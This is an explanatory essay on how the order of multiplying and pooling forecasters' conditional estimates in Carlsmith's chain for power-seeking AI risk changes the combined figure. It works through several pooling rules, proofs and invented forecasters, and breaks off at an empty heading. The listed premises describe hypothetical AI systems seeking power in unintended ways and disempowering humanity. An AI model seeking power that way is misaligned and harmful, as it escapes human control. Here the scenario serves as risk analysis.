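# Multiplying then pooling versus pooling then multiplying conditional AI risk estimates

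## What is the choice between multiplying first and pooling first?

Researchers often estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that would all have to happen to lead to it, giving each one a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities. Such a list is a conditional chain. Part of its appeal is that two people who disagree about the final figure can find the step they disagree on.

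When several people fill in the same chain, an analyst who wants to report one figure for the group has to pool their answers. Pooling means turning several people's probabilities for one event into a single number by a fixed rule, the most familiar being the ordinary average. The analyst can multiply each person's answers into a personal total and then pool the totals (multiply first), or pool everyone's answers to each step and then multiply the pooled steps (pool first). Both procedures use the same answers and seem reasonable, but their results can differ by a factor of ten or more. Which result is higher depends in part on the pooling rule.

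### Chains and the product rule

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a chain that several later estimates reuse. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and it covers the period up to 2070. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And their models of the world capture, reasonably accurately, what follows from gaining and keeping power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Cut down to a line each, his six premises are:

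1. It becomes possible, and financially feasible, to build APS systems.
2. Given 1, there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Given 1 and 2, APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Given 1 to 3, some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them).
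5. Given 1 to 4, some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Given 1 to 5, the disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe, loosely an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

The word "given" changes what a respondent has to estimate. Someone answering premise 4 judges how likely trillion-dollar damage would be in a world where the first three premises had come true, which can be very different from how likely it is from where the world stands now. Carlsmith says the probability of such failures goes up a lot once he takes premises 2 and 3 as true.

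The licence to multiply comes from the product rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Carlsmith put 65% on premise 1, and 80% on premise 2 given premise 1. Out of 100 imagined futures, then, 65 contain affordable APS systems, and 80% of those 65, which is 52, also contain strong incentives to build them. The probability of both is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%. Applying the rule again at each further step gives the whole chain:

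P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

His six numbers multiply to about 5%, an overall estimate he had raised to above 10% by May 2022.

The rule does not require the steps to be independent. This is easiest to see when a chain is written as layers of protection that must all fail. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model of this kind. One layer is alignment, where powerful AI systems spare humanity because their goals prevent them from destroying it. Another is oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity. The model is based on the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each slice is a barrier, each hole is a failure, and an accident needs a path through a hole in every slice. How much safety the slices provide depends on how reliable each one is and on whether the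 holes in one are independent of the holes in the next.

Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If the second layer fails in half of the cases where the first has failed, they fail together 5% of the time (10% × 50%). The product rule is correct in both cases as long as the second number is the probability that the second layer fails given that the first has failed.

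The product of a chain of conditional estimates covers only the route that the chain describes. Carlsmith pointed out that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, so his product is a lower bound. He suggested adding perhaps a percentage point or two for those other routes.

### Four pooling rules

Theorists have studied pooling for decades, usually under the name "opinion pools". *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes the linear pool, an arithmetic average, and the logarithmic pool, a geometric mean, as the two most common and best-studied kinds. Both allow weights, so an analyst can trust some people more than others, but the calculations below weight everyone equally. Order is also an old concern, and some of the axioms proposed for pooling rules require an operation to give consistent results whether it is carried out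 before or after pooling. For conditional chains, the question is whether pooling and multiplying commute, meaning that either order gives the same result.

One of the rules works on odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 10% to odds of 1/9. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o). Near 100%, a small difference in probability makes a large difference in odds, so 99% corresponds to odds of 99 and 99.99% to odds of 9,999.

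Now take three people who give 10%, 20% and 90% for the same event.

- Arithmetic pooling, also called linear pooling, takes the ordinary average of the probabilities: (10% + 20% + 90%) ÷ 3 = 40%.
- Raw geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities, here the cube root of their product: ∛(0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90) = 26.2%.
- Odds pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back: ∛(1/9 × 1/4 × 9) = 0.63, and 0.63 ÷ 1.63 = 38.6%.
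- The median is the middle answer, 20%.

The second rule is "raw" because it leaves out rescaling. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) applies geometric pooling to a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The analyst takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possibility, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Without rescaling, they generally sum to less than one. The three people above must give 90%, 80% and 10% to the event not happening, and the geometric mean of those figures is 41.6%. Adding the 26.2% for the event happening gives a total of only 67.8%.

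Dividing 26.2 by 67.8 rescales the probabilities to sum to 100% and gives 38.6%, the same figure as odds pooling. For a single yes-or-no question, odds pooling is equivalent to geometric pooling followed by rescaling. Raw geometric pooling leaves out the rescaling, which makes it hard to defend as a general way of combining forecasts, though it has a property that matters a great deal for chains.

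The rules also differ in how they treat extreme answers. If one person in a group of ten says 50%, the arithmetic pool cannot drop below 5%, however low the other nine answers are. The two geometric rules have no such floor, and one answer very near zero can pull either of them far down. Odds pooling is just as sensitive to answers near 100%, and it fails at exactly 100%, where the odds have no finite value. The median is unaffected by how far out the extremes lie.

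### Aida and Bjorn

The answers can be arranged in a grid, with one row for each person and one column for each step. Multiplying first means multiplying the answers in each row and then pooling the products. Pooling first means pooling the answers in each column and then multiplying the pooled values.

Each order has a practical advantage. Pooling first lets an analyst include a respondent who answered only four of the six questions, and it gives a group estimate for every step as well as for the whole. Multiplying first keeps each person's answers together, which can matter because Carlsmith's premises are, as he admitted, imprecise enough that two people who disagree about one may have different things in mind. One person can keep to the same interpretation throughout the chain, while the pooled answers to a single question may mix several.

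Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* surveyed people on a version of Carlsmith's chain and arrived at a headline risk of about 1.6%. A commenter's example shows how much the order of multiplying and pooling can affect the result. It has two invented forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, whose opinions get equal weight. Aida puts 10% on each of six steps, so her total is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million (0.0001%). Bjorn puts 99% on each step, so his total is 0.99 to the sixth power, or about 94%.

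With arithmetic pooling, an analyst who multiplies first averages 0.0001% and 94% to get 47%. An analyst who pools first averages 10% and 99% at each step to get 54.5%, then raises 0.545 to the sixth power to get 2.6%.

Odds pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of their product. An analyst who multiplies first pools the odds of the two totals, about 0.000001 for Aida and 16.1 for Bjorn. The result is 0.0040, which is a probability of 0.4%. An analyst who pools first uses the odds at each step, 1/9 for Aida and 99 for Bjorn. Their product is 11, its square root is 3.32, and the pooled probability for the step is 3.32 ÷ 4.32, or 76.8%. Multiplying six such steps gives 20.6%.

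Raw geometric pooling of the totals gives √(0.000001 × 0.941) = 0.00097, or 0.097%. Pooling each step first gives √(0.10 × 0.99) = 31.5%, and raising that to the sixth power also gives 0.097%.

The commenter stated only two of these pooled results, 47% and 0.4%. Every other figure in the table comes from arithmetic on the same twelve answers.

| Pooling rule | Multiply first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|
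| Arithmetic pooling | 47% | 2.6% |
| Odds pooling | 0.4% | 20.6% |
| Raw geometric pooling | 0.097% | 0.097% |

The median needs no row of its own, because with only two people it is the same as the average.

Two people's opinions about six steps can therefore produce a combined estimate anywhere from about one in a thousand to nearly one in two. Few real forecasters differ as widely and uniformly as Aida and Bjorn, and milder disagreement produces smaller gaps. But the commenter thought that some researchers are more optimistic than others across the board.

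The commenter contrasted the 47% with the 0.4%, arguing that averaging the totals is like saying that the world is either the one Aida describes or the one Bjorn describes, while taking a geometric mean or breaking the forecast into stages is like saying that each of them is probably right about some steps and wrong about others. The first interpretation describes averaging totals well, but the second combines two methods that the table separates. The 0.4% matches odds pooling applied to the two finished totals, so both of the commenter's figures belong in the multiply-first column, and they differ because the pooling rule changed. Breaking the forecast into stages before pooling gives 2.6% if the analyst averages each stage, or 20.6% if the analyst pools the odds.

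Whether pooling first raises or lowers the estimated risk depends on the pooling rule. Switching from multiplying first to pooling first makes the estimate about 18 times smaller under arithmetic pooling but about 51 times larger under odds pooling. As a result, arithmetic pooling gives a far higher estimate than odds pooling when analysts multiply first, and the reverse is true when they pool first.

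The gaps are larger with six steps, but two are enough to produce them. If Aida and Bjorn again answer 10% and 99% at every step of a two-step chain, arithmetic pooling gives 49.5% when the analyst multiplies first and 29.7% when the analyst pools first. Odds pooling gives 41.4% when multiplying first and 59.0% when pooling first. Raw geometric pooling gives 9.9% in both orders.

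## When does geometric pooling give the same answer in either order?

Raw geometric pooling gave Aida and Bjorn the same combined risk in both orders, but odds pooling did not. Odds pooling differs only by adding a rescaling, so the rescaling must be why the order matters. Leaving it out has a drawback that no other rule for pooling one event at a time avoids.

### The raw geometric mean commutes

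Let G be the geometric mean across people. If n people give the probabilities a₁ to aₙ for an event, then

G(a) = a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × … × aₙ^wₙ

The exponents are the people's weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. With equal weights, each exponent is 1/n, so G is the nth root of the product.

In a two-step chain, person i gives aᵢ to the first step and bᵢ to the second step given the first, for a total of aᵢ × bᵢ. An analyst who multiplies first computes G(ab), and an analyst who pools first computes G(a) × G(b). These are equal, because a power of a product is the product of the powers:

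G(ab) = (a₁b₁)^w₁ × … × (aₙbₙ)^wₙ = G(a) × G(b)

Each further step adds one more factor to both sides, so the result holds for a chain of any length.

The argument works only if each person has the same weight at every step. An analyst might prefer to give specialists more weight on the questions they know best, but then the two orders give different answers. Suppose one person gives 10% to the first step and 90% to the second, while a colleague gives 90% and then 10%. Both totals are 9%, so pooling the totals gives 9% whatever the weights. If the analyst pools first and gives each person three quarters of the weight on the step they rated at 10%, each pooled step is 17.3% and the product is 3%. If each person instead gets three quarters of the weight on the step they rated at 90%, each pooled step is 52% and the product is 27%.

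A skipped question has the same effect, because leaving someone out of one step gives that person no weight there and everyone else a little more. Even raw geometric pooling therefore gives the same answer in either order only if the analyst restricts it to people who answered every question in the chain.

### The cost of leaving out the rescaling

The shortfall seen earlier, where the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite summed to only 67.8%, appears whenever people disagree. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average with the same weights, and the two are equal only if everyone with a positive weight gives the same answer. So G(p) is at most the average of the p's, and G(1−p) is at most the average of the (1−p)'s. Those two averages sum to exactly one, which gives

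G(p) + G(1−p) ≤ 1

For Aida and Bjorn, the shortfall is very large. Their probabilities that the chain does not complete are 99.9999% and 5.9%, which have a geometric mean of 24.2%. An analyst who applies raw geometric pooling to their probabilities of catastrophe reports a risk of 0.097%. Pooling their probabilities of safety the same way and subtracting the result from 100% gives a risk of 75.8%. Raw geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the analyst pools or multiplies first, but that answer depends heavily on whether the analyst pools probabilities of catastrophe or of safety.

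### Why no other rule escapes

Could some other rule commute with multiplication and also give probabilities that add up? Let F be any rule that turns a group's probabilities for an event into one probability. Suppose that F is continuous (small changes in the group's probabilities make only small changes in the result), that it respects unanimity (if everyone gives p, the result is p), and that F(ab) = F(a) × F(b).

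Take answers above zero. F is then above zero too, because multiplying everyone's answer by a suitable factor makes the group unanimous at some positive p, and F could not reach p from zero. That makes it safe to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log F(ab) = log F(a) + log F(b)

The logarithm of the pooled figure is therefore an additive function of the logarithms of the individual answers. The only continuous functions of that kind are weighted sums:

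log F(a) = w₁ log a₁ + … + wₙ log aₙ

Undoing the logarithm gives the weighted geometric mean. No weight can be negative, because if someone with a negative weight gave a low estimate and everyone else gave 100%, the pooled figure would exceed 100%. The weights must sum to one, because when everyone gives the same estimate, the pooled figure must equal it.

If the pooled probabilities of an event and its opposite must also sum to one, then F(1−p) = 1 − F(p). With a weighted geometric mean, they sum to less than one whenever two people with positive weights disagree. Only one person can therefore have a positive weight, and the pooled estimate is always that person's estimate.

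Norman Dalkey, one of the originators of the Delphi method of consulting experts, published a result of this type at the RAND Corporation in 1972, under the title *An Impossibility Theorem for Group Probability Functions*. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* credits him with proving that four demands cannot all hold:

- One function turns the individuals' probabilities for an event into the group's probability.
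- The same function does this for the event's probability given how all the other events turned out.
- The function respects unanimity.
- It does not simply copy one person.

The proof above reaches Dalkey's conclusion in a way that suits chains of conditional probabilities. If the same function must pool estimates of P(A), P(B given A) and P(A and B), the product rule forces it to commute with multiplication. Adding the requirement about opposites then gives Dalkey's conclusion.

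*On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* objects that Dalkey's theorem rests on a "context-free" assumption. This assumption requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event, and not on which event it is. The note rejects this as unreasonable and points to known methods that do without it. Joint geometric pooling, described below, also does without it. But an analyst who applies one formula to six columns of survey answers, one column at a time, is still making the assumption.

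The conflict shows up even in small examples. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* describes two people with beliefs about events A and B. One gives A 20%, and gives B 40% if A happens and 60% if it does not. The other gives A 80%, and gives B 80% if A happens and 30% if it does not. Averaging each step gives 50% for A and 60% for B given A, so a 30% chance that both happen. If the same beliefs are written with B first, the two people's probabilities are 56% and 70% for B, and 14.3% and 91.4% for A given B. Averaging these steps gives 63% for B and 52.9% for A given B, so a 33.3% chance that both happen.

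Odds pooling of each step also gives a result that depends on the order, 31.0% when A comes first and 36.2% when B does, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Raw geometric pooling gives 22.6% both ways, because each person's two numbers multiply to the same probability for A and B together (8% and 64%) in either order. The paper proves that no rule for pooling each conditional probability separately can avoid such inconsistencies if it gives proper probabilities, respects unanimity and does not copy one person.

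### Why odds pooling is higher when the analyst pools first

In terms of G, the formula for odds pooling is

pooled probability = G(p) ÷ [G(p) + G(1−p)]

An analyst who multiplies first applies this formula once, to the totals. An analyst who pools first applies it to each step and multiplies the resulting fractions. The numerators of those fractions multiply to the geometric mean of the totals, because the product of geometric means equals the geometric mean of the products. Both orders therefore have the same numerator, 0.00097 for Aida and Bjorn, and only the denominators differ.

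When the analyst multiplies first, the denominator is the sum of G over two outcomes: the chain completes, or it does not. When the analyst pools first, it is a product of one bracket per step. With two steps, multiplying out the brackets gives

[G(a) + G(1−a)] × [G(b) + G(1−b)] = G(ab) + G(a(1−b)) + G((1−a)b) + G((1−a)(1−b))

This is the sum of G over four outcomes: both steps happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. With six steps, there are 64 outcomes. Pooling first is therefore the same as assuming that each person forecast every combination of yes and no, and gave each step the same probability whether or not the earlier ones happened. Nobody who fills in a conditional chain forecasts that, since someone who gives 10% to Carlsmith's fourth premise, assuming the first three, hasn't said how likely the fourth is if the second is false.

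Joint geometric pooling uses only the outcomes that the answers describe. A six-step chain has seven such outcomes, since it can fail at any of the six steps or pass them all. Each person's answers determine a probability for each outcome. Aida, for example, gives 90% to failing at step 1, 9% (10% × 90%) to passing step 1 and failing at step 2, and so on. The analyst takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each outcome, then divides each mean by the sum of all seven.

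All these methods fit one formula, the raw geometric pool of the totals divided by the sum of G over the outcomes distinguished. For Aida and Bjorn it gives these results:

| Method | Outcomes distinguished | Sum of G over them | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw geometric pooling | no rescaling | 1 (by definition) | 0.097% |
| Odds pooling, multiply first | 2 | 0.243 | 0.40% |
| Joint geometric pooling | 7 | 0.139 | 0.70% |
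| Odds pooling, pool first | 64 | 0.0047 | 20.6% |

The sum shrinks as the list of outcomes gets finer, and this holds for any group and any chain. Suppose an analyst splits one outcome into two parts, to which each person gives the probabilities x and y. Let s be the share of the outcome that a person assigns to the first part, x ÷ (x + y). Since G commutes with multiplication, G(x) = G(x+y) × G(s) and G(y) = G(x+y) × G(1−s). Adding them gives

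G(x) + G(y) = G(x+y) × [G(s) + G(1−s)] ≤ G(x+y)

The last step applies the inequality about opposites again, this time to the shares. Splitting an outcome leaves the sum unchanged only if everyone splits it in the same proportions.

Splitting the outcome "the chain does not complete" gives the list of seven outcomes, and splitting those seven gives the list of 64. So with odds pooling, pooling first gives an answer at least as high as multiplying first, and joint geometric pooling gives an answer between those two or equal to one of them. Raw geometric pooling gives an answer no higher than the lowest of the three.

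There is a good argument for rescaling besides tidiness. In *Toward a Theory of Group Estimation* (1975), Dalkey scored the rescaled geometric mean of a group's forecasts with the logarithmic rule, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Whatever the real probabilities are, the group's expected score equals the average member's expected score plus a bonus, which is the logarithm of 1/(the sum of G). The sum is never more than one, so the bonus is never negative.

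For Aida and Bjorn, the joint pool gives whichever of the seven outcomes happens about 7.2 times the geometric mean of their two probabilities, because 7.2 is roughly one divided by the sum of those means over all seven outcomes. The factor would be larger with 64 outcomes, but that is a poor argument for pooling first, because the score would then be for a forecast of 64 combinations that neither of them made.

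### When the gap is small

Both orders give the same answer if everyone agrees on every step. When all estimates are strictly between 0% and 100%, this is the only case in which odds pooling gives exactly the same answer in both orders.

The two orders give nearly equal results much more often than exactly equal ones. The pool-first result is at most the multiply-first result divided by the product of G(p) + G(1−p) over all the steps. If two people give 40% and 60% at each of six steps, G(p) + G(1−p) is 0.98 at each step and the product is 0.885. The pool-first result can therefore be at most 13% higher than the multiply-first result, and the actual figures are 1.56% and 1.40%. For Aida and Bjorn, G(p) + G(1−p) is 0.41 at each step, so the upper limit is a factor of more than 200.

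The brackets are also close to one when all the step probabilities are small. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so odds pooling behaves almost like raw geometric pooling, which gives the same answer in either order. For example, if one person gives each of two steps 1% and another gives each 4%, pooling first gives 0.0404% and multiplying first gives 0.0400%. The gap is also negligible when the probabilities are close to one. If the two people instead give each step 99% and 96%, both orders give 96.0%.

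The two orders can give different answers even when forecasters agree on one step of the chain. Suppose Cora and Dan both give 50% to the first step, but Cora gives 2% to the second step and Dan gives 98%. Pooling first gives 50% for the first step. The odds for the second step are 1/49 and 49, and their geometric mean is 1, which is a probability of 50%. The pooled risk is therefore 25%.

An analyst who multiplies first starts from totals of 1% and 49%. Halving Cora's 2% roughly halves her odds, from 1/49 to 1/99, but halving Dan's 98% cuts his odds by a factor of 51, from 49 to 0.96. Their odds no longer cancel, and the pooled risk is 9%. A step everyone agrees on can therefore widen the gap between the results of the two orders, by moving someone's total away from the top of the scale, where odds are very large.

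### New evidence

Joint geometric pooling has a property called external Bayesianity, which odds pooling of separate steps lacks. If everyone updates on the same evidence using Bayes' rule, pooling the updated opinions gives the same result as pooling the original opinions and then updating the pool. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022), a survey of pooling methods, describes this property as desirable when people have the same data but started from different opinions.

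Suppose a deadline passes and Cora and Dan learn that their chain has not completed. They want to know the probability that step 1 happened anyway. Cora had given 50% to failing at step 1, 49% to passing it and failing at step 2, and 1% to passing both. With the last outcome excluded, her probability that step 1 happened is 49/99, or 49.5%. Dan had given the same outcomes 50%, 1% and 49%, so his is 1/51, or 2.0%. Pooling the odds from these updated probabilities gives 12.3%.

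Joint geometric pooling gives the same figure if the analyst pools before the news arrives. The geometric means for the three outcomes are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.07, and dropping the last leaves 0.07 ÷ 0.57, which is again 12.3%. If the analyst instead pools the odds of each step before the news, the group forecast is 50% for each step. The chance of failing is then 50% at step 1 and 25% at step 2, so the updated probability that step 1 happened is one third.

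To update on news, each person multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that depends on how well the outcome fits the news, then rescales. If everyone uses the same factors, geometric pooling gives the same answer before or after the update. Multiplying everyone's probability for an outcome by k also multiplies the geometric mean by k, because the weights sum to one and so G(kx) = k × G(x). The individual rescalings together multiply every outcome's geometric mean by one common constant, which the final rescaling removes.

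Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2013), in *Groupthink*, give a further reason to care about updating by extending "Dutch book" arguments to groups. These arguments show that someone who breaks the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak hold that a group's probabilities should also change by conditionalization, which means moving to the old probabilities given the new evidence. They treat this as a constraint on which pooling rules are acceptable.

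External Bayesianity covers only evidence that everyone shares and interprets the same way. If Cora alone learns something and her weight is one half, the pool moves by only the square root of the factor she applies to her own opinion.

### Why later disagreements lower the pooled probability of the first step

Joint geometric pooling lacks marginalization, the property that pooling whole forecasts and then reading off an event's probability gives the same result as pooling people's probabilities for that event alone. For Aida and Bjorn, the joint pool gives a 68% probability of failing at step 1, and so a 32% probability of passing it. Pooling the odds from their step 1 answers alone gives a 77% probability of passing.

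The joint pool gives the first step 0.14 ÷ 0.64, or 22%, even though Cora and Dan both gave it 50%. Unanimity guarantees that the pool preserves a group's agreement when its members agree on the whole forecast, but not when they agree on only one part.

This happens because splitting an outcome shrinks its pooled total. Failing at step 1 ends the chain, so that outcome is not split. Passing step 1 is split into success and every later way of failing, and people who disagree about later steps divide it in different proportions. The geometric means of the pieces then sum to less than the geometric mean of the whole. For any step, the joint pool's odds equal the ordinary pooled odds times the sum of G over the outcomes of the rest of the chain. For Aida and Bjorn's first step, that sum is 0.141, which cuts the odds from 3.32 to 0.47.

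The multiplier gets closer to one as fewer steps remain. Aida and Bjorn each gave the same answer at all six steps, but the joint pool's conditional probabilities for the steps are 31.9%, 32.8%, 35.4%, 42.6%, 57.6% and 76.8%. These multiply to 0.70%, the joint pool's probability for all six steps, because the joint pool is a probability distribution and obeys the product rule. Only the last equals the figure from pooling that step's odds alone. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* uses the same fact in its algorithm for computing this kind of pool, which calculates the final conditional probability first and then works backwards.

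The result therefore depends on which step people disagree about. If Cora and Dan's dispute (2% against 98%) came first and the agreed 50% second, the joint pool would give 25%, the same as pooling the odds of each step and then multiplying. With the dispute second, it gives 10.9%. Joint geometric pooling matches pooling each step first whenever people disagree only about the first step.

Adding a question that has no bearing on the risk of catastrophe can also change the pooled risk. Suppose someone asks Aida and Bjorn how likely a failure at step 1 is to become public before 2050, and they answer 1% and 99%. This splits "fail at step 1" into two outcomes on which they disagree strongly, and including both in the joint pool raises the pooled risk from 0.70% to 1.5%. An analyst who uses joint geometric pooling therefore has to choose the list of outcomes in advance and defend it.

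No formula can remove this defect without giving up something else. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* cites Christian Genest's 1984 proof that no rule can satisfy both marginalization and external Bayesianity if it respects unanimity and does not copy one person. Koliander and colleagues show that, for continuous quantities, only weighted averages satisfy both marginalization and unanimity. They also show that external Bayesianity allows only weighted geometric means with rescaling, provided that the pooled figure for each outcome, before rescaling, depends only on the figures people gave for that outcome.

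### Zeros, certainties and unequal weights

If anyone answers 0%, every geometric rule gives a pooled estimate of 0%. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) combined eight experts' opinions about the flow of steel through the United States economy in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*. They point out that the rescaled geometric pool is zero wherever any expert's probability is zero, while an average keeps every value that at least one expert finds plausible. In a chain, a 0% at one step makes both that person's total and the pooled step zero, so the group's estimate is zero in either order. Giving the person less weight does not help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

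If one person gives a step 0% and another gives it 100%, odds pooling is undefined for that step. Joint geometric pooling is also undefined if every outcome gets 0% from at least one person, because the pooled values are then all zero and can't be rescaled. Koliander and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the rescaled geometric pool only for opinions that are positive everywhere.

Analysts can replace zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If nine people say 10% and one says 0%, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a raw geometric pool of 6.3%, and replacing it with 0.0001% gives 3.2%. Raw geometric pooling still gives the same answer in either order if the analyst replaces the zeros in the original grid of answers. If the analyst replaces zeros separately among the steps and among the totals, the two orders can give different answers.

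Answers of 100% cause a different problem, and here the order matters. Suppose one person gives 100% and then 50% to a two-step chain, and another gives 10% and then 50%. Pooling the odds for the first step gives 100%, so the 10% has no influence and pooling first produces 50%. Multiplying first produces totals of 50% and 5%, which pool to 18.7%. If the analyst pools first, a respondent who types 100% to mean "almost certainly" can therefore determine the group's estimate for that step.

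As long as each person keeps the same weight throughout, unequal weights change the size of the gap but not how the methods rank. With nine tenths of the weight on Bjorn, odds pooling gives 88.8% if the analyst pools first and 75.4% if the analyst multiplies first. With nine tenths on Aida, the figures are 0.0034% and 0.0005%, which still differ by a factor of more than six. The gap closes only when one person has all the weight.

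## What does the order change when the pool is an average or a median?

Odds pooling depends on the order because it rescales the estimates. Arithmetic pooling does not rescale them, but Aida and Bjorn's pooled estimate was still 47% in one order and 2.6% in the other. The difference comes from the covariance between people's answers to different steps, which measures how much people who give high answers to one step also tend to give high answers to another.

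### The covariance identity

Suppose several people with equal weights answer a two-step chain. Person i gives aᵢ to the first step and bᵢ to the second step given the first, and the group averages are ā and b̄. Write each answer as the average plus a deviation, so that aᵢ = ā + dᵢ and bᵢ = b̄ + eᵢ. Person i's total is then

aᵢbᵢ = āb̄ + āeᵢ + b̄dᵢ + dᵢeᵢ

Averaging over everyone removes the two middle terms, because deviations from an average sum to zero. That leaves

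average of aᵢbᵢ − āb̄ = average of dᵢeᵢ

The left side is the multiply-first result minus the pool-first result, and the right side is the covariance. The covariance is positive if people with above-average estimates at one step tend to have above-average estimates at the other, and negative if they tend to have below-average ones.

Three groups who use only the answers 10% and 99% show each possibility:

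| Answers to the two steps | Multiply first | Pool first | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person gives 10% and 10%, another 99% and 99% | 49.5% | 29.7% | +0.198 |
| One person gives 10% and 99%, another 99% and 10% | 9.9% | 29.7% | −0.198 |
| Four people give the four possible combinations | 29.7% | 29.7% | 0 |

The pool-first result is the same in every row because the step averages are the same. Averaging each column discards the information about who gave which answers.

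With two people, the covariance is a quarter of (a₁ − a₂) × (b₁ − b₂), so it is zero only if they agree on at least one step.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 10% and 50%. At those two extremes, the chance of two heads is 1% or 25%, which averages to 13%. But the average chance of heads on one toss is 30%, and squaring that gives 9%, which is lower by 0.04, the covariance.

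They consider this a flaw in averaging. The tosses are independent whatever the coin's bias, but in the averaged forecast a first head raises the chance of a second from 30% to 43% (13% ÷ 30%). Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) state the general result for two people in *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of pooling methods. If both people consider two events independent, the events are also independent in their average only if the two agree on the probability of one of the events or one person has all the weight. This is the same condition as the one for zero covariance.

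Kyburg and Pittarelli also show how an opponent could exploit someone who bets at the averaged odds. The opponent sells a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys one for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair under the averaged forecast. If the coin's real chance of heads is 30%, the opponent expects to gain $10. The expected gain is zero at the two extremes, 10% and 50%, and the bettor expects to lose money only if the real chance lies between them.

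### How the gap builds up over six steps

A six-step chain has 15 pairs of steps, and each pair can add to the gap or reduce it. Each person's answer for a step equals the step's average times (1 + r), where r is the person's relative deviation from that average. Expanding the product of the six (1 + r) factors and averaging over people gives the ratio of the multiply-first result to the pool-first result. This ratio equals 1, plus the average product of the two steps' r values for each of the 15 pairs, plus terms that involve three or more steps.

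Suppose two people give 40% and 60% at every step. Their relative deviations from the average are −0.2 and +0.2, so each pair of steps contributes 0.04. The 15 pairs contribute 0.60 in total, and the remaining terms add 0.024. Multiplying first therefore gives 1.62 times as much as pooling first, or 2.54% against 1.56%. This mild disagreement matters much less under odds pooling, where the two orders differ by only about 12% on the same answers.

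For Aida and Bjorn, the gap grows as follows:

| Steps in the chain | Multiply first | Pool first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 49.5% | 29.7% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 48.6% | 16.2% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 8.8% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 47.6% | 4.8% | 9.9 |
| 6 | 47.1% | 2.6% | 18.0 |

Each extra step cuts the pool-first result by 45.5%. The multiply-first result hardly falls after the second step, because by then half of Bjorn's total makes up nearly all of it, and his total shrinks by only 1% a step.

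In a chain of three or more steps, pairwise correlations can miss part of the difference between the two orders. Suppose four people answer a three-step chain. One gives 90% to every step, and each of the others gives 90% to a different step and 10% to the other two. The covariance between any two steps is zero. But multiplying first gives totals of 72.9%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.9%, which average 18.9%, while averaging first gives 50% for each step and a product of 12.5%.

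### Changing the weights along the chain

An analyst can pool step by step and still get 47%, but only by changing people's weights from one step to the next.

Arithmetic pooling of whole forecasts implies a probability for each step. The pooled probability of reaching a step is the average of people's probabilities of reaching it, and the pooled probability of reaching and passing it is the average of their totals up to and including that step. Dividing one by the other gives

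pooled answer = (R₁a₁ + … + Rₙaₙ) ÷ (R₁ + … + Rₙ)

Here aᵢ is person i's answer to the step, and Rᵢ is the product of that person's answers to all the earlier steps. This is an average of the answers to the step, weighted by the probability each person gave to reaching it.

At step 1, Aida and Bjorn have equal weight and the pooled answer is 54.5%. Aida gave 10% to reaching step 2 and Bjorn gave 99%, so their weights there are 0.10 ÷ 1.09 and 0.99 ÷ 1.09, or about 9% and 91%. The pooled answer rises to 90.8%. Continuing in this way gives these figures:

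| Step | Aida's weight | Bjorn's weight | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.0% |

The pooled answers multiply to 47%, exactly the average of the two totals, because each step's denominator cancels the numerator of the step before.

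The changing weights also stop the result from depending on which event comes first. In the earlier two-person example, averaging each step gave a 30% or 33.3% chance that both A and B happen, depending on the order. With the adjusted weights, the answer is 36% in either order, which is the average of the two people's own probabilities for both events, 8% and 64%.

### Why the weights move

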